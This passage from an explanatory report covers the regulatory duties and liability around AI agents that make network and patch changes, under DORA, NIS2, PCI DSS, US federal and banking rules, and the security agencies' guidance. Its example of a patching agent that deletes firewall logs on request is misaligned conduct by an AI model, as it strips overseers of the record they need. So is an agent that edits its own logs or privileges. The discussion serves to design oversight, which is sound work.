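DORA affects network changes much more directly than the AI Act does. It requires financial companies to record, test, assess, approve, carry out and verify every change to their systems, including changes to firmware and security settings. Its detailed rules require the people or departments that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. They also require a plan for abandoning or reversing a failed change.

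An AI system that proposed, approved and installed a patch would conflict with that independence rule. A bank could argue that its staff had approved the whole class of change in advance, as they do for standard changes under ITIL. DORA doesn't make clear whether that is enough. In an emergency, a bank may use a faster procedure but must document and reassess the change afterwards.

NIS2 sets general security duties, which the EU has spelled out for cloud companies, data centres, managed service providers and some other digital businesses. These businesses must document changes and, depending on the risk, test them beforehand. They must test patches before using them in production, get them from trusted sources and install them within a reasonable time. They may skip a patch if it would do more harm than good, but they must record why. If an AI agent fails to patch twelve laptops by mistake,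 there is no recorded reason, so the business can be in breach even if no attacker ever finds the laptops.

A company outside these sectors may still have agreed to similar duties by accepting payment cards. PCI DSS requires changes to the systems it covers to have documented approval by an authorised party, a security test, and a procedure for returning to a secure state. It also requires companies to install critical patches within a month of release.

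### What US agencies must do

For all but their least sensitive systems, US federal agencies must follow the change-control rules in SP 800-53. They must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types for its effect on security, record the decision, and restrict who can make changes. Because an agency chooses which types to control, it could leave routine browser updates to an AI system and still review each firewall change.

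SP 800-40, the patching guide by Souppaya and Scarfone, offers only advice. It recommends preparing separate plans for routine patches, emergency patches, emergency protection when no patch is available, and machines that cannot be patched. A company with such plans has already done much of the work of sorting changes into classes.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) set federal patch deadlines in a directive issued on 10 June. Each deadline depends on whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of these factors, which reduce to five rules.

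| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to at least three questions | 3 days |
| Known attacks, and yes to at most one other question | 14 days |
| No known attacks, but an exposed machine and either an automatable attack or total control | 14 days |
| No known attacks, and either an exposed machine with no other risk factor or an automatable attack on an unexposed one | 60 days |
| No to every question, or yes only to total control | Next major upgrade |

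If attacks are known and would give total control, the three-day deadline comes with a duty to check whether someone has already broken in.

The same patch can have different deadlines on different machines. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control, but cannot automate the attack. An agency would have three days to patch a server on the internet and 14 days to patch a laptop that outsiders cannot reach. The fast rollout schedule in the earlier example starts its last group after two days, so it could meet both deadlines. Microsoft's default delays hold back the last group for nine days, so they could meet only the laptop's deadline.

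Even a three-day deadline for fixing a flaw leaves time for a person to approve a firewall rule, and few flaws are that urgent. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But organisations that fully repaired flaws on CISA's list in 2025 took a median of 43 days, so many agencies will have to patch much faster.

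CISA encourages private companies to adopt the same approach but cannot require it. However, some companies that sell cloud services for federal use will have to follow similar rules, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises those services, is making such rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

### How US banking agencies treated AI agents

In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their guidance on the risks of models, which banks use for tasks such as judging credit. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI and is meant for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with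 Risk-Based Approach*.

The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out, according to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. Banks must also tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and the agencies' examples include a failed system change that causes widespread outages. KPMG expects the agencies to ask for information about AI agents next. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to bring such systems under regulation rather than exclude them.

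### What the security agencies recommend

The most relevant official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with CISA, the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It is not legally binding, but a court or an insurer could use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

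The agencies recommend that the people who design or run a system, never the AI, decide which actions need a person's approval. They would require approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, letting traffic out of the network or deleting critical records. The firewall rule in the running example would need approval because it opens a path to an outside server.

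They recommend giving an agent only the access its current task needs, issuing short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, and preventing it from changing its own privileges. In one of their examples, an agent that installs patches can write to any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. They therefore advise holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

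They want companies to be able to undo an agent's work and restore the agent itself to a version known to behave well. Until standards mature, companies should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out patching the payroll server even with approval, but the same document explains how to approve high-impact actions. The limit makes more sense for systems that act alone. In July 2026 the Australian agency advised increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

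### Records that can explain a decision

SP 800-53 requires an audit record to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who or what was involved. Such a record is often enough to explain an ordinary program's action, because an engineer can run the program again with the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an AI agent may act differently when given the same prompt again. The company therefore has to save what the agent received and produced at the time.

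For the firewall rule in the patching job, a useful record would contain the following.

| What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The notice, ticket and inventory exactly as the agent read them | False or outdated information |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | A fault introduced by an update |
| The rule the agent proposed and the rule the firewall received | Tampering or a software error in between |
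| Each check, its result and the requirements it tested | A check that failed, missed something or never ran |
| The standing permission, or the approver's name, screen and time spent | Whether a person had a fair chance to notice |
| The firewall's response, later alarms and any rollback | How long the harm lasted |

All these entries should carry the same change number, since one job may leave records in five systems. Software other than the agent should write the log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. The agencies also recommend recording the agent's reasoning. That record can help an investigator find the mistake, but it is weaker evidence than the saved inputs because a model's explanation may not match what led to its choice.

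Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for network changes. If nobody notices an overly broad firewall rule for a year, a company that kept its logs for only six months will no longer have the record of who allowed it.

### Operator, software vendor and model provider

If the new rule exposes the order-processing server and customers' data leaks, customers and regulators will turn first to the company that runs the network. Under DORA, a financial company remains fully responsible for meeting its duties even when it buys the service from someone else. The company is also unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own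 actions.

The company can then try to recover its losses, but its chances depend on the cause. If it gave the agent too much access or an outdated inventory, it will probably bear the loss itself. If the vendor's software skipped the verifier, the company may have a claim against the vendor. If the model provider changed the model without the promised notice, the vendor or the company may have a claim against the provider. Without the records above, the company may be unable to tell these cases apart.

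Contracts often cap a supplier's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. If the example company pays \$100,000 a year and a bad change costs it \$1,000,000, such a cap leaves it with at least \$900,000 of the loss. It should use the full \$1,000,000 when deciding how accurate the system must be, unless the contract clearly provides for more compensation.

Delta Air Lines is testing such limits in court. It sued CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, which it said had cost it more than \$500 million. CrowdStrike relied on the limits in its contract and said Delta was to blame for its own slow recovery. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence. Delta also says it had not agreed to automatic updates. A company that lets a vendor's agent change its network should state in the contract which changes it has authorised.

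A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a company's own lost sales, so whether the company can recover those still depends on the contract.

Insurance may not cover the losses from a wrong change. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of large companies' losses. Some policies pay only for interruptions caused by an attacker, unless the customer has bought extra cover for system failures. A report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker, found significant gaps in standard policies' coverage of generative AI. A company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a harmful change that its own AI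 system made with valid credentials.

### The approver who takes the blame

When an AI system only advises, the log records who approved each change. That person can be blamed for a decision they had no real way to check. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions.

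An employer usually has to compensate outsiders for an employee's honest mistake, but the employee may still be disciplined, and senior managers can be penalized personally. In 2023 a British regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. It found that he had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them enough. It would be unfair to hold an engineer with 96 seconds per request to the same standard, because the engineer lacks the authority Abarca had to demand better evidence.

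For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task, and to support them. Companies whose systems aren't high-risk could apply the same test to the people who approve AI changes to their networks. If an engineer approved a faulty firewall rule but couldn't see which machines it affected, or had no time to look, the manager who designed the approval process should answer for the mistake.

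When a system acts alone, it can be unclear who is responsible for a wrong change: the people who bought it, configured it or monitored it. The security agencies recommend assigning responsibility clearly in advance. The company could name one owner for each class of change, who decides what the system may do, sees its failures and can withdraw its permission. Under NIS2, senior management must approve and oversee the organisation's security measures and can be held liable for breaches, so these owners need to report to a senior manager.
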